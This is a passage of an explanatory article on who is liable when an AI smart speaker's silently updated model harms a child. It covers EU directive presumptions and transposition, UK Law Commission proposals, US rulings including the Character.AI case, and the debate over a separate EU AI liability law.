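The model developer has a defence if the defect came from the speaker's design and not from the model. For example, it could argue that the assistant provider had removed a filter meant for children. OpenAI might have made a similar argument about FoloToy's Kumma, but it knowingly let toymakers use its models, which would make it harder to blame FoloToy alone.

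### Evidence and presumptions

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the family has made a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require a company to present technical records in a form a judge can understand.

A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

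- the company fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose
- the product breaks a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, the family may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of this complexity, and a family would not have to explain how the AI works. The companies can contest every presumption.

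These rules should help the family a lot if the provider has kept good records. Disclosure covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never recorded which model replied may have nothing to hand over. A court might still count the missing record against the company if another law required that record. However, no general EU law requires a home speaker to record its model version. The family should also consider claiming against all three companies, because the directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the case.

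### Countries that may be late

The EU's 27 countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. As of 5 December, several seemed likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Some countries have probably advanced since. Austria had finished consulting on a draft by 12 November, but Januschewsky found that the government had still not sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline.

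A delay matters because people generally cannot rely on a directive alone in a claim against a private company. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and an injured person might be able to claim against the state for the delay.

National laws may also differ once passed. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would let less difficult cases trigger the presumptions. This would help claimants, but the directive generally does not let countries be more generous to them than its text is, so companies may challenge the wording.

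### Britain: proposals for 2027 and beyond

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, strict liability in Great Britain rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and applies to physical products. A maker can avoid liability under the act if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. A family in Great Britain would therefore find it difficult to claim for either of the example speakers. Northern Ireland has to apply the new EU directive, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a family in Belfast may have stronger rights than one in Birmingham.

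The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, began reviewing the 1987 act with its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). One question was whether "product" should include software, and in October 2026 the commission provisionally concluded that it should. Its *Product liability* proposes to cover AI systems however companies deliver them, clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, and compensate people for lost data. It also proposes a new framework for psychiatric harm and a presumption of defect in cases with exceptional problems of evidence.

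Much of this resembles the EU directive, but the British plan goes further by expressly including design features of social media and other online platforms. It would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The details will matter a great deal for silent updates, because including software in the definition of a product would achieve much less if makers could still rely on a model having been safe when it was sold.

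None of this will help families soon, because the consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the Law Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year, and Parliament would then have to act. The government also plans a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

### The United States: product or speech?

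American product liability comes mainly from state law, and courts have long distinguished products from ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms. The court treated the book's contents as ideas and expression, not a product. A company that makes smart speakers could make the same argument about a speaker's advice about matches.

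Recent rulings have been more open to claims about software. In November 2023 a federal judge in California, handling cases against social media companies, refused to decide whether a whole platform was a product. She examined its features separately and let some claims proceed, including those about parental controls and age checks.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. A mother had sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its Character.AI app. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component maker, which suggests that model developers can face such claims too. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

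These rulings give the family with the burned child reason to focus its claims on the product's design. A claim that the speaker had no filter for children, or that the provider did not test the new model, resembles those that judges have allowed. A claim that the sentence about matches was defective looks more like the mushroom case. The distinction between design and content is hard to maintain for a language model, because its design determines which sentences it produces.

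Congress has shown more interest in larger dangers. A bipartisan group of senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main example is cyberattacks by AI agents, so the proposal may do little about household products.

### Does Europe need a separate AI liability law?

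In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules. It would have made it easier for people bringing fault-based claims to get evidence and to connect a company's mistake with the harm. In May 2025 the European Parliament's consumer committee recommended rejecting it as redundant, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*. The Commission withdrew it that year, and in December Parliament's legal committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

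The argument returned in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, when Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people would call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovative. She wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

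Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, telling members that national governments had been reluctant and that no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He also argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has a good answer to Kokalari, which is that fines under the act punish companies but do not compensate victims. Soares reports this in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, drawing on an interview with Benifei in Jahangir (2026). Most of the act's product rules would not apply to an ordinary speaker anyway. But the phone charger example is a poor argument for another law, because the Product Liability Directive will already treat AI much like a charger.

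A separate law would be most useful for losses that the directive leaves out, such as discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial harm. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help with some of these, but victims would still have to show fault. A July 2025 study for Parliament went further and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. A rule limited to high-risk AI would probably not cover the speaker.

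A narrow law on updates to products sold before December 2026 would deal with the clearest gap in the speaker cases. Opponents can reasonably ask to see how the new directive works before adding another law, but its first official evaluation is not due until December 2030, and those older products will remain in homes for years.

### What the threat of a claim can prevent

Liability gives companies a reason to test updates before anyone gets hurt, even if no inspector would notice the change. A device maker that may have to pay for harm caused by its provider's model will want notice of each model change, test results and a right to recover its costs. Insurers could charge less to companies that keep version records. The law firm Reed Smith already advises businesses to check that their insurance covers software, lost data and psychological injury.

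Companies have less incentive to test updates when few people claim compensation. Suppose a bad update would cause 40 burns, each costing a family €20,000, for a total of €800,000. If only one family in ten recovered its loss, the companies would pay €80,000. A €200,000 test that prevented every burn would spare families the full €800,000 in losses, but the companies would save €120,000 by skipping it. Many families might never connect the burn with the speaker, and the companies would pay nothing for losses that fall outside the directive.

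When a provider runs several models at once, it can also be hard to prove which one gave a harmful reply. Suppose the provider sends half of its conversations to an old model that gives harmful replies in 1 conversation in 1,000, and half to a new model that does so in 3 in 1,000. If the family has a recording of a harmful reply but no record of the model version, there is a 75% chance that it came from the new model. If the new model handled only 1% of conversations during a gradual release, the chance would be about 3%.

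If the court treats the harmful reply as a defect in itself, the family may not need to show which model produced it to claim against the device maker, because the speaker failed either way. Identifying the model matters much more if the court judges each model by its failure rate, or if the family wants to claim against one of two developers. A family with no recording may be unable to show that the assistant gave the advice at all.

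Companies that keep no version records may benefit from this gap. Lawmakers could remove that advantage by letting courts presume a defect when those records are missing.
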